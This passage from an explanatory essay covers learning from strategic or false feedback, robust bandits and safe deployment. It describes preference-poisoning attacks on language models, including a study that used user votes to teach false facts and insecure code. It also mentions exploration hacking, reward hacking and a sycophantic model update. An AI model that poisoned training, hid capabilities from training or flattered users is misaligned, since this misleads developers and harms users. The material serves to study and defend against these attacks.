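Spammers and fraudsters have stronger reasons to learn the rule than most loan applicants. Ahmadi and colleagues trace research on learning from strategic people back to a 2004 model by Dalvi and others. Hardt and colleagues describe early work of this kind as zero-sum, meaning that one side gains what the other loses. A zero-sum model suits spam better than lending, where the lender and a good applicant both gain from an approval.

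Many companies keep their decision rules secret and retrain them when offenders adapt. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach and found that it can perform poorly and may never settle, like the alternating predictions described earlier. For example, if a payment company blocks purchases from new devices, criminals may switch to older ones. Once a retrained model stops treating new devices as a sign of fraud, they may switch back because new devices are easier to get.

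A company can break this cycle by relying on things that offenders can't easily change. Hardt and colleagues tried this on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily reword a message, but removing a link to malware defeats the purpose of sending it. A classifier that accounted for how hard each feature was to change did better than a standard one, even when there was only a little gaming and the estimates of difficulty were rough. The data were real, but the researchers had to model how spammers would respond, so this is weaker evidence than the Kenyan experiment.

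Björkegren and colleagues measured how hard it is to change different kinds of phone use by paying people in Kenya to change theirs. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than how much the length varied. A fraud team can check which features changed most after its earlier updates, since it can't run this experiment on criminals.

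Making a rule stricter is, on its own, a poor defence against fraud. Honest customers usually don't know the rule and won't change anything to satisfy it, but criminals will, so the stricter rule may mostly block honest customers. Björkegren and colleagues suggest looking for features that the people you want to accept can change easily and the people you want to reject can't. One example is a request to confirm a purchase on the cardholder's phone. The owner can do this in a few seconds, but a thief who has only the card number would also need access to the phone.

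## What if the feedback itself is false?

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter. Tay soon began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline about 16 hours after launch. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. In a statement, it called Tay a machine learning project and said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns" (Ingram, 2016).

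Outsiders still don't know how much Tay, Microsoft's chatbot, learned from the users who appeared to corrupt it. Many of its offensive posts came from a feature that made it copy whatever a user typed after "repeat after me", which requires no learning. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) claimed that Tay stored the copied text and reused it in later replies. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* claims that the feature was a leftover rule from an older chatbot library. Neither blog offers confirmation from Microsoft. Tay also produced some offensive answers without copying, which could have come from users' messages or from its original data. The episode is therefore weak evidence about poisoning, which means supplying false data or feedback to change what a model learns, though it is good evidence that users can quickly make a public chatbot misbehave.

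### What the attacker controls

An applicant who alters an application is trying to win one decision, and people who approve of flattering answers are sincere, so neither is poisoning. The damage a poisoner can do depends on whether they control votes, labels, cases or identities, and on how many they control.

Someone who controls only votes can approve or disapprove of what the system produces. A dishonest employee who controls labels might record defaults as repayments. Much of the recent research concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and a model learns from their choices. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) distinguishes attackers who reverse existing comparisons from those who add new ones, since only the latter can choose what the comparisons are about.

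An attacker with many false identities can also get around limits on what one person may do. Suppose a fraud ring learns that the lender is making 200 trial loans to a group it normally refuses, and adds 500 false applicants to the 1,000 real ones. About 67 of the trial loans go to the ring, which repays them all. If 15% of the real borrowers default, the expected number of defaults falls from 30 to 20. The lender approves the group if there are fewer than 20 defaults, so the chance of wrongly approving it rises from under 2% to almost one half. The ring pays about 6,700 in interest. If it gains 900 from each later default, it more than recovers this with eight defaults.

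### Why honest users may not outvote attackers

Suppose 950 honest users rate an answer at 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and 50 attackers all rate it at 1. The average rises only to 0.24. But if the question is rare and only 10 honest users rate the answer, the same attackers raise the average to about 0.87.

With $n$ honest voters who average 0.2, it takes more than $0.6n$ attackers to push the average above 0.5. That is more than 570 attackers for the common question but only seven for the rare one. Attackers can choose the question, so a service's total number of users is a poor measure of its safety.

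### Poisoning a language model with votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025; later revised) tested whether one user could poison a language model in this way. The attacker could choose what to ask and how to vote, but the model wrote every answer. The study mainly used Zephyr-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. In the standard setup, 200 of 2,000 training examples (10%) were poisoned and the rest were ordinary feedback.

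They first estimated an upper limit on the effect by putting false examples directly into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Ordinary user access had smaller and less consistent effects.

| What the attacker tried to teach, with ordinary access | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended answers |
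|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 51% or 65% false, depending on the attack (5% before) | Little effect in the standard setup |
| False financial news | 81% false (34% before) | Little effect in the standard setup |
| Insecure computer code | 53% insecure | 60% insecure |

Each multiple-choice question had only two options, so a model that guessed would be wrong half the time. A rise in wrong answers from 5% to 51% therefore shows that the model stopped favoring the right answer, but not that it learned the false one. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16% of open-ended answers contained the false content. The result for code is more worrying, because the model wrote the insecure version without being shown it as an option. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has than to replace facts it has learned.

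Diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary feedback gave little protection. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers attribute this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. This is the problem of rare questions again, because few of the many honest users voted on the subject of the attack.

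A routine check might miss the attack, because the model's score on a test of general knowledge barely changed. But the researchers simulated the users' records and didn't test a commercial service, which may have defences they couldn't examine. The training method may matter too. The effects they report for a second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), are much smaller, at 11% for multiple-choice questions and 5% for open-ended answers, although they call the results comparable.

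### What Exp3 guarantees

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire developed Exp3, the variant of Hedge for bandit feedback. Like Hedge, it keeps regret low against any sequence of true losses but can't detect false ones. If someone falsifies the reports, its guarantee applies only to the reported losses.

The gap between the two is easy to bound. Let $C$ be the total amount by which false reports change the losses, counting the largest change to any action in each round. The learner's true loss is at most $C$ more than its reported loss. The best rule's reported loss is at most $C$ more than its true loss. Therefore

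$$\text{true regret} \le \text{reported regret} + 2C.$$

With two actions and 1,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound rises from about 53 to 93 if an attacker chooses 20 completely false reports in advance. On the lender's scale, where one unit of loss is worth 1,000, the extra 40 comes to 40,000. Exp3 doesn't need $C$ as an input, but it keeps trying every action to guard against a worst case, which adds loss even if that case never occurs.

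### When the attacker reacts

Regret doesn't count how people would have reacted to a different rule, so it can completely fail to reflect the harm an attacker does. Suppose a group of spammers watches a moderation system's first decision. If the system removes their post, they flood it with spam permanently, and every later action has a loss of 1. If it leaves the post up, they go away, and every later loss is 0. A system that removes the post therefore loses in every later round, but its regret over those rounds is zero because no other action would have done better once the flood had started.

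In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a stricter measure called policy regret. If the loss in round $t$ depends on all the learner's actions so far, policy regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a_1,\dots,a_t)-\min_a\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(a,\dots,a).$$

The second sum is what the learner would have lost by choosing $a$ from the start, including the effect on the attacker. In the example, policy regret is almost $T$. No learner can keep it low against every opponent with unlimited memory, because one early choice can have permanent consequences and the learner can't know which choice is safe.

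The problem is easier if the attacker reacts only to the last few decisions. The learner can then repeat each action for a block of rounds much longer than the attacker's memory, so that most of the block shows how the attacker responds to that action. This slows learning, so policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$. For a million decisions, that is 10,000 rather than 1,000, ignoring constants.

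### Corruption budgets

Learners that assume a stable world can stop testing a poor action early, which makes them efficient but easy to fool. Suppose action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 50%. A learner tries each 100 times, then uses whichever did better for 9,800 more rounds. If an attacker turns 20 of A's successes into failures, A appears to succeed only 40% of the time. The learner then chooses B and loses about 980 successes over the remaining rounds.

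It can avoid this if it knows that at most $C = 20$ reports are false. After $n$ trials of each action, 20 false reports can change the difference between their success rates by at most $20/n$. The learner should therefore keep testing until A leads by more than that. If the attacker reduces A's true lead of 0.1 by the full $20/n$, this happens when

$$0.1-\frac{20}{n} > \frac{20}{n},$$

or after 400 trials of each action. Ignoring chance variation, these tests of B cost about 40 successes, or $2C$, instead of 980. The cost now grows in proportion to the number of false reports.

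This protection can fail if there are more false reports than the assumed $C$. A learner that assumes 100 false reports when there are none will need 1,000 trials of each action to drop B, instead of the few hundred it might need to account for chance variation alone.

In 2018, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme proposed a method for when $C$ is unknown. It runs several copies of the learner and randomly assigns each round to one of them. A slow copy, which might get only one round in 32, receives on average one in 32 of the false reports. When a slow copy rejects an action, the faster copies must reject it too, so an attacker who has corrupted the faster copies' data can't keep them on a bad action for long. Regret still grows in proportion to $C$, but with a larger multiplier than when $C$ is known, because the slow copies take longer to learn.

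A total that grows in proportion to the number of decisions is a more basic problem. If 2% of reports are always false, $C$ is 20 after 1,000 decisions and 2,000 after 100,000. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when feedback comes from comparisons, no method can guarantee that average regret goes to zero under such growth. Average regret can still go to zero if the total grows more slowly than the number of decisions.

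### Recent work on false comparisons

Shi and colleagues study a learner that gets a comparison from each of $M$ sources in each of $K$ rounds. A source's error in a round is the gap between its probability of preferring an answer and the ideal probability. If each source's errors add up to at most $\omega$, their method's regret grows like

$$\sqrt{K/M}+\omega.$$

With 10,000 rounds and $\omega = 20$, this is about 70 for four sources and 30 for 100 sources, if we ignore constants and logarithms. More sources reduce the random noise but not the error they may share. Averaging all the sources and treating the result as unbiased can produce regret of order $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or 2,000 in this example. The paper's method avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still very uncertain.

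*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies the same idea to rare bad outcomes. Ni and Lai judge a policy by its average result in, say, the worst fifth of cases. A false comparison does the most harm where the learner has little other evidence, so their method limits the influence of comparisons there. Its regret bound still grows in proportion to the number of false comparisons, and when only the worst fifth counts, that part of the bound is five times as large as for an ordinary average.

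In simulations with 6,000 rounds and 20 false comparisons, the method had about half the regret of a version that gave every comparison full weight. A third method, which assumed all feedback was honest, sometimes had lower regret than the robust methods. But with 80 false comparisons, its estimated range for the true reward excluded the true value at some point in all ten runs. A high-stakes operator who relied on that range would take risks without knowing it. The simulated problem was very small, and the robust method needs a valid upper limit on the number of false comparisons.

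In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) consider language models that train on a fixed set of comparisons between two answers. They calculate how much reversing each label would change training, then remove the comparisons with the largest possible effect, without trying to identify which labels are false. This effect depends on how different the two answers are, not on which one the label favours, so an attacker can't disguise it by reversing labels.

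They tested this on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, 30% of which they reversed to make the test deliberately severe. They measured damage as the model's statistical distance from one trained on clean data. When the attack targeted the most influential comparisons, removal cut the damage from 0.155 to 0.018. Removal helped much less against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. In that test, the versions with and without removal both had a penalty for moving far from the original model, and removal reduced the damage by only 9.3%, from 0.130 to 0.118.

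Removal also discards honest data. The defender has to assume how many reversals there are, and the guarantee no longer holds if that number is too low. In tests of smaller attacks, the defence could do more harm than the attack. The main results are for a simple model that scores numerical descriptions of text, so they don't show how well removal would protect a full language model.

### Safeguards and their costs

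Operators rarely know how many reports are false, so they also need ways to make false feedback harder to submit and easier to remove.

| Safeguard | What it helps against | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on each source's influence | One account that votes hundreds of times | Wastes some feedback from active honest users. False accounts can get round it. |
| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | Excludes some honest people without documents or with a need for anonymity. Doesn't stop real people whom an attacker pays. |
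| Robust average, such as a median | A few extreme votes among many | Fails when attackers are the majority, and can erase minority views. |
| Trusted reference data | False feedback on questions that experts have also judged | Takes expert time. Attackers may answer the checked questions honestly. |
| Delay before use | A sudden, coordinated burst | Slows down real corrections. A patient attacker can spread the votes out. |
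| Provenance records | Damage that the operator discovers later | Requires storage, raises privacy concerns and prevents nothing on its own. |

Caps and identity checks work best together. With a cap of five examples per account, the 200 poisoned examples in the MIT study would require 40 accounts, which are easy to get if accounts are free. Identity checks could make them harder to get. But if the 50 attackers on the rare question were real people with one vote each, a cap wouldn't stop them. A median wouldn't either, because they outnumber the honest voters five to one.

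Trusted data would help in that case. If only 20% of qualified experts would approve the answer, the chance that at least six of ten would approve it is below 1%. A public approval rate of 87% would then clearly differ from the experts' rate. The operator can't ask ten experts about every question, so it could start with the questions where a few accounts supply most of the votes.

Delaying feedback is a bigger problem for some systems than for others. Cursor updates every five hours, so holding feedback for a day would put it almost five versions behind. The lender already waits a year for repayments and can check borrowers' identities in the meantime.

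Provenance records should show who supplied each piece of feedback and which model versions learned from it. Deleting false feedback doesn't undo its effect on the weights, so the operator usually has to roll back to a version from before the attack and retrain it without that feedback. Without the records, the operator might have to discard months of honest feedback as well.

### When the unusual votes are honest

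Filters can discard honest feedback from people with unusual views. Suppose 1,000 users judge whether a post is abusive. Fifty of them belong to a small community and recognise a coded insult, and the other 950 see nothing wrong. A common robust average drops the highest 5% and lowest 5% of votes before averaging. This removes all 50 votes for "abusive", so the result is the same as if nobody had objected. That would be the right result if the 50 were attackers making a false complaint, but the votes would be identical either way.

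Much of the theory has the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues measure every source against a single ideal preference, so a group with different but reasonable values counts as a source of error. They contrast this with research that treats disagreement as a reflection of several valid goals. That approach suits moderation better, but it gives the operator less reason to dismiss a coordinated group.

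A fairer filter would look at how votes arrived rather than which opinion they support. Fifty new accounts on one device are suspicious, while fifty long-standing accounts with varied histories probably belong to real people. Timing is weaker evidence, because honest people also act together after a news story or a campaign, so holding a suspicious cluster for human review seems better than deleting it automatically. The reviewers should include people who know the community concerned, since a panel drawn only from the majority could miss the same insult.

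## How can a system learn without making errors it cannot afford?

A learner can have low regret and still ruin its operator, because regret is a total over many decisions and its bound grows with the largest possible loss. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (2002), Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that the expected regret of Exp3, the bandit version of Hedge, is at most

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,(b-a)\sqrt{TK\ln K}$$

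over $T$ decisions with $K$ actions, when every reward lies between $a$ and $b$.

Suppose the lender has a trusted baseline policy that earns 10 per application on average, and uses Exp3 to choose between it and a new policy. Each decision brings between −900 and 100, so $b-a$ is 1,000. Over 10,000 decisions the bound is about 309,000, or 31 per decision. So if the baseline is the better policy, the theorem allows an expected loss of 21 per decision where the baseline would have earned 10. The tighter bound used earlier, which came to 53 for 1,000 decisions, gives 17 per decision here. Even that bound doesn't rule out an overall expected loss until about 28,000 decisions.

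Exp3 would usually do much better than this, but the lender can't be sure of that in advance. A better algorithm wouldn't help much, since Auer and colleagues prove that every learner has regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ on some problems.

Regret also does not depend on when the errors happen. A learner that loses a million on its first decision and makes no more errors has an average regret of 1 after a million decisions, and the average keeps falling towards zero. It is a no-regret learner by the usual definition, even if the first decision bankrupted the lender.

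### Low stakes and high stakes

How much a learning system's errors matter depends on whether the operator can correct them afterwards. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a setting low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do serious harm before anyone retrains it.

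Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming good decisions afterwards, and let $k$ be the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from a given one. For the low-stakes case, Christiano aims for a total result over $T$ decisions that is within order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$ of what an aligned system, one that acts as its developers intend, would achieve. The bound is meaningful only if $\rho k$, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

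The lender fails this test, although no single loan could ruin it. One wrong decision costs at most 900, but the lender makes 52,000 decisions before the first outcome arrives. Its possible loss in that time, $\rho k$, is therefore 46.8 million, while the baseline policy earns only 520,000 a year. Cursor's coding model is much closer to low-stakes, because programmers can reject a bad edit and the company can retrain the model within hours. Shortening the delay can therefore lower the stakes as much as reducing the loss from each decision.

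Christiano argues for relying on retraining because the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from each decision. If the operator could measure each shortfall correctly and the loss were convex, ordinary gradient descent would keep the total within the bound. When conditions change, the system does badly for a while and then adapts. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so he offers a heuristic argument for them rather than a proof. He also accepts that nobody can measure the true value of every decision, since some consequences take years to appear.

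Christiano himself raises the objection that small errors can add up to a disaster if nobody understands them. A society with many safeguards against sudden change could still deteriorate in thousands of small steps. Retraining corrects an error only if the feedback identifies it as one, and the earlier cases of reward hacking show how easily feedback can fail to do so. In a later comment on *low stakes alignment*, a reader claims that existing techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The sycophantic GPT-4o update only partly supports this claim, because OpenAI could reverse the update within days but had first trained the model on a reward that made it worse.

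Another objection is that the definition rules out the most worrying behaviour by assumption. It requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, but many accounts of AI risk are about systems doing that. Christiano replies that he is dividing the problem in two and starting with the half he can define. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it gives an operator no reason to believe that its setting is low-stakes.

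An operator can try to limit what a system can do while it learns. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how an AI company could argue that a system doing its research is safe. In the design, one copy of the system answers questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then returns a report, and the company resets the data centre. Training continues throughout, with two AI systems debating an answer and a human judging the debate.

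The argument is meant to show that the share of bad answers stays below some limit, so it works only where the company can tolerate a few of them. At an error rate of 0.1%, 10,000 answers would include about ten errors, which may be acceptable in research reports but not in commands to a power station. The argument also needs evidence that the model isn't exploration hacking, which means avoiding strategies that training would reward so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to get this evidence, and they don't think anyone can currently make a strong argument of this kind.

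### Conservative bandits

An operator that already has a working policy can limit how far the learner's performance falls below that policy's. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a fictional company that wants to test new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any time. An A/B test on 10% of visitors would stay within that limit but might be slow to find the best version.

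They require that after every round $t$, the learner's total expected reward is at least a fixed share of what the baseline would have earned:

$$r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_t \ge t\,\mu_0\,(1-\alpha).$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the baseline's expected reward per round, $r_1$ to $r_t$ are the expected rewards of the actions the learner chose, and $\alpha$ is the allowance. The difference between the two sides is the learner's budget. Each use of the baseline adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to the budget, and a poor trial reduces it.

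Suppose the lender allows itself to fall 5% behind a baseline that earns 10 per decision. It uses the baseline for $t-1$ decisions and then makes one trial loan that could lose 900. Even if the borrower defaults, the total must be at least $9.5t$, so

$$10(t-1)-900 \ge 9.5t,$$

which means that the trial must wait until decision 1,820, almost two weeks into the year. In Wu and colleagues' own model, expected rewards are never below zero, and the same calculation with a worst result of zero allows a trial at decision 20. A website that shows a bad page loses one visitor's clicks, whereas a default wipes out the baseline's earnings from 90 applications.

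How long the lender must wait depends heavily on what it can rule out beforehand. Suppose it wants to give a group it normally refuses the 200 trial loans described earlier.

| The worst result that the lender can't rule out | Shortfall per trial loan | Decisions needed for 200 trial loans |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the group repay | 60 | 24,000 (24 weeks) |
| 70% of the group repay | 210 | 84,000 (84 weeks) |
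| Nobody repays | 910 | 364,000 (7 years) |

The first two rows limit only the expected loss, so an unlucky group of borrowers could still push the lender's actual profit below the required minimum. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives, which is safer for an operator that could run out of money but slows learning when single losses are large. The lender's 12-month delay slows learning further, because a cautious lender would have to count each trial loan as a default until the borrower repaid it. Under the strictest version, the lender could have only about 28 trial loans outstanding after a year.

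Wu and colleagues compare two algorithms. The simpler one, BudgetFirst, uses the baseline until its budget is large enough to cover any later losses, then starts to learn. Conservative UCB learns as it goes. In each round it finds the action with the highest plausible value, as LinUCB does, then cautiously estimates the budget that would remain after taking it. If the estimate is negative, it uses the baseline instead.

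With one alternative to the baseline, a 5% allowance and a baseline reward of 0.5, the factor $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ is 40. BudgetFirst multiplies the usual regret by this factor, while Conservative UCB adds a term proportional to it. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, regret is about 40,000 for BudgetFirst and about 1,040 for Conservative UCB. Some extra regret is unavoidable, because Wu and colleagues prove that every algorithm that satisfies the constraint must incur roughly as much as Conservative UCB in the worst case. If the rewards can follow any pattern, the extra term in their bound grows with the square of the factor, from 40 to 1,600. They leave open whether a better method could avoid this.

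Later work adapts the idea to more realistic decisions. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) lets the learner use information about each case, and also covers situations where the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward in advance. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which every action must bring at least the required share of the baseline's reward. For the lender, every loan would then need an expected profit of at least 9.5, which means a repayment chance of at least about 91%. The lender could never test the group it believes has an 85% chance of repaying, however much profit it had saved up.

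A budget makes sense for money, since last month's profit can pay for this month's loss, but much less sense for harm to people. A hospital that has saved more patients than expected can't use that to justify a treatment that might kill someone, so it needs a limit that applies to each decision.

### Learning where the limit is

The operator often knows that a safety limit exists but not where it is. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) studies a learner that must stay within such a limit in every round while learning about it from noisy measurements of the actions it takes.

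As a simplified example, suppose a drug's side effects grow in proportion to the dose and become unacceptable when their severity score exceeds 1. Each milligram adds between 0.05 and 0.2 to the score, depending on the population, and doctors don't yet know the exact figure. A dose of 5 mg is safe even in the worst case, and doses up to 20 mg might be safe. After enough measurements at 5 mg, the doctors narrow the effect to between 0.08 and 0.12 per milligram. They now know that 8.3 mg is safe and that anything above 12.5 mg isn't, so they can raise the dose to 8.3 mg and measure again.

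Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm works the same way with more general actions. It keeps every version of the limit that still fits the measurements. The optimistic set contains the actions that at least one of these versions allows, and the pessimistic set contains the actions that all of them allow. A standard online learner proposes an action from the optimistic set, aiming for the best one that might be safe. The algorithm then turns the proposal into an action from the pessimistic set, which is almost certainly safe.

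Without an initial set of safe actions, even the learner's first action could be unsafe. The learner also needs some regularity in the world, so that it can use the results of safe actions to infer something about untried ones. In the drug example, the straight-line relationship provides this regularity. If side effects could instead jump suddenly at 9 mg, the learner could not predict the jump from any number of measurements at 8 mg. Sridharan and Yoo prove that when safe actions reveal too little about better ones, no safe algorithm can bring its average regret to zero. For linear limits, they achieve regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, improving on the $T^{2/3}$ of earlier work on this problem.

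Their guarantee holds with high probability, but only if the true limit is among the versions the algorithm started with. The lender could use small loans as its safe starting point and raise the amount as people repay. Honest borrowers might well behave regularly, but a fraudster can repay three small loans to qualify for a large one, so good behaviour at one level would reveal very little about behaviour at the next.

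### Asking for help

When no action is safe to try, the learner can ask someone who knows what to do. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, from a serious medical error to a large cyberattack. Each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities.

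The product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each decision is a much stricter measure than their average. A system that avoids catastrophe 99.99% of the time on each decision has a $0.9999^{10000}$, or about 37%, chance of avoiding it throughout 10,000 decisions.

In each round, the learner can act on its own or ask a mentor, who shows it what to do in that case. It never observes the probabilities of avoiding catastrophe. Its regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds minus its own. This total has to go to zero as the number of rounds grows, whereas an ordinary learner needs only its average regret per round to do so. The learner should also ask about a smaller and smaller share of cases.

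In general, this is impossible. Plaut and colleagues prove that any learner that asks a mentor about a vanishing share of cases can have regret approaching 1, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. Their proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so advice about one section gives the learner no information about the others.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the learner asks for help 1,000 times. It gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000 (when $L$, defined below, is 1). With about 450,000 wrong guesses, the learner has roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

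The guarantee becomes possible when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an ordinary online learner could learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm runs a version of Hedge over the possible patterns and asks for help at random in a small share of rounds. It also asks for help before taking an action if the current case is too different from every earlier case in which the mentor took that action. Hedge keeps the number of errors down, and asking about unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each error can be.

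If each case has $n$ features, the regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. The table applies these rates to a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Features describing each case | Limit on the added chance of catastrophe | Share of cases sent to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 25% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% |

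With ten features, the guarantee is close to useless even after the mentor has handled most of the cases. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but a hospital or a lender can rely little on the theorem at realistic problem sizes.

The guarantee also depends on a good mentor, who must follow a fixed policy and be available whenever the learner asks. Plaut and colleagues think a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

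The other main assumption, local generalisation, is that advice about one case is nearly as good for a similar one. If two cases are a distance $d$ apart, using the advice from one in the other adds at most $Ld$ to the risk, for some fixed number $L$. This seems reasonable for road conditions or symptoms but doubtful for fraud, where a forged application may match an honest one in every field the lender records.

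Alternatively, the learner can test an action before carrying it out, for example by having a person or a simulator assess the plan. In one such model, Exp3 needs only about $T^{5/6}$ tests over $T$ decisions, or 10% of them when $T$ is a million, and its bound doesn't grow with the size of the catastrophe. But the learner must start with estimates of each action's risk that are never too low and not far too high overall. It also needs one action that is always safe, such as refusing an applicant for a loan. A self-driving car at speed has no such action. Plaut and colleagues replace the risk estimates with a mentor and similarity between cases, which are probably easier to find.

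Their first paper covers decisions that don't change what the learner faces next. The follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the approach to environments where an action can have permanent effects. It proves that average regret and the share of cases sent to the mentor can both go to zero without anyone resetting the environment.

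### Deferral to people

In practice the mentor is usually an employee with a queue of cases. Deferral means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it, and its value depends on how often that person is right. Suppose an applicant is equally likely to belong to a group that repays 95% of the time or to one that repays 85% of the time, and the lender expects to break even if it makes the loan without a review. A loan officer who could always tell the groups apart would make the case worth 25 on average, but one who is right 80% of the time makes it worth only 15. If the second officer's review costs 15 in staff time, the lender gains nothing by deferring.

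Deferring more cases to a reviewer can increase errors. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a week, including 20 serious errors, and one reviewer has 33 hours to check the decisions.

| Cases deferred each week | Time per case | Errors among them | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 minutes | 15 | 80% | 8 |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 18 | 60% | about 9 |

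In this invented example, with 100 deferrals, five of the remaining errors never reached the reviewer and the reviewer missed three. Deferring more cases would reduce the first kind of error, and giving the reviewer more time per case would reduce the second. An operator should measure both kinds, which requires checking a random sample of all decisions, including those the system made alone.

Unlike the mentor in the theory, reviewers can also share the system's blind spots. The earlier estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about misconduct suggests that experience alone doesn't prevent this. A loan officer waits a year to find out whether an approval was right. Attackers can also flood the review queue. If a fraud ring submits 300 strange applications in a week, those applications may crowd out the 100 that most need attention.

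Deferring cases to loan officers can supply some of the missing outcomes if the officers approve people the system would have refused, but these hand-picked loans can't replace randomly chosen trial loans.

### Simulation and old records

A system can also practise in a simulator, where errors do no harm, as the car-racing program mentioned at the start did. It can try any action there, but the simulator's predictions about actions untried in the real world come from its builders' assumptions. If the lender built a simulator from its past loans, those loans would provide no evidence about the group the lender always refuses. If the simulator predicted that 95% of that group would repay when the true figure was 85%, the lender would lose about 50,000 a year by acting on that prediction.

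Offline learning trains a new policy on the records of an old one. The outcomes are real, but they cover only the actions that the old policy took. A lender that has never lent to a particular group might use records from a competitor that has, though the competitor's customers could differ in ways that neither company recorded.

Neither simulation nor old records can remove the need for some live experience in a changing world. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general systems will always meet situations in use that they never met in the lab. But both methods can make the live part much safer. If the lender could conclude from the competitor's records that at least 85% of the group would repay, rather than at least 70%, the wait for its 200 trial loans would fall from 84 weeks to 24.

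## How should an update be tested, released and withdrawn?

Every update replaces a policy that has a track record with one that has none. An operator can limit the risk by running a series of checks on each new version, called the candidate, before it takes over. Suppose the lender's current model approves 600 of its 1,000 weekly applicants and earns 10 per application on average. The candidate would approve only 500 of those 600.

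### Freezing and testing the candidate

The engineers first freeze the candidate, which means saving an exact copy of everything that affects its decisions, including the weights, the code that prepares the data, the approval cut-off and any stored instructions. If someone lowers the cut-off from 90% to 88% after the tests, the released version will not be the one that was tested.

They then test the frozen copy on protected data, which played no part in its training. It helps to include old failures. OpenAI, for example, replayed a small set of internal tasks on which a model had previously misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI said everything they missed was minor. This kind of test shows whether known problems are under control but reveals little about new ones.

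Protected data also become less reliable with reuse, because each time engineers see a score and adjust the model, they learn something about the particular cases in the test. Suppose the lender holds back 1,000 loans, half of which defaulted, and tests 500 models that predict repayment by tossing a coin. An engineer keeps the models that score above half, reverses the predictions of the rest, and combines all 500 by majority vote. The combined model will be right on about 71% of the held-back loans but only 50% of new ones. Blum and Hardt described this trick in 2015 as a way to climb the leaderboard of a machine learning competition. Engineers can do much the same thing by accident over a few hundred rounds of improvement.

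The lender can limit the damage by counting how often it uses each test set and replacing it regularly, since new loan outcomes arrive every week. It can also use the "reusable holdout", which Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015. Engineers have no direct access to the protected data. Instead, a program compares each model's score on the protected data with its score on the training data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the protected cases. If they differ, it returns the protected score with some random noise added. The lender can then reuse the data for many more tests, although each disagreement reveals some information about the data and reduces the number of reliable tests left.

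### Running it without effect

Next, the candidate runs in "shadow mode", where it records a decision on every live application but only the current model's decisions take effect. The lender can check that the candidate handles real data without crashing, and its loan officers can read the 100 applications a week on which the two models disagree.

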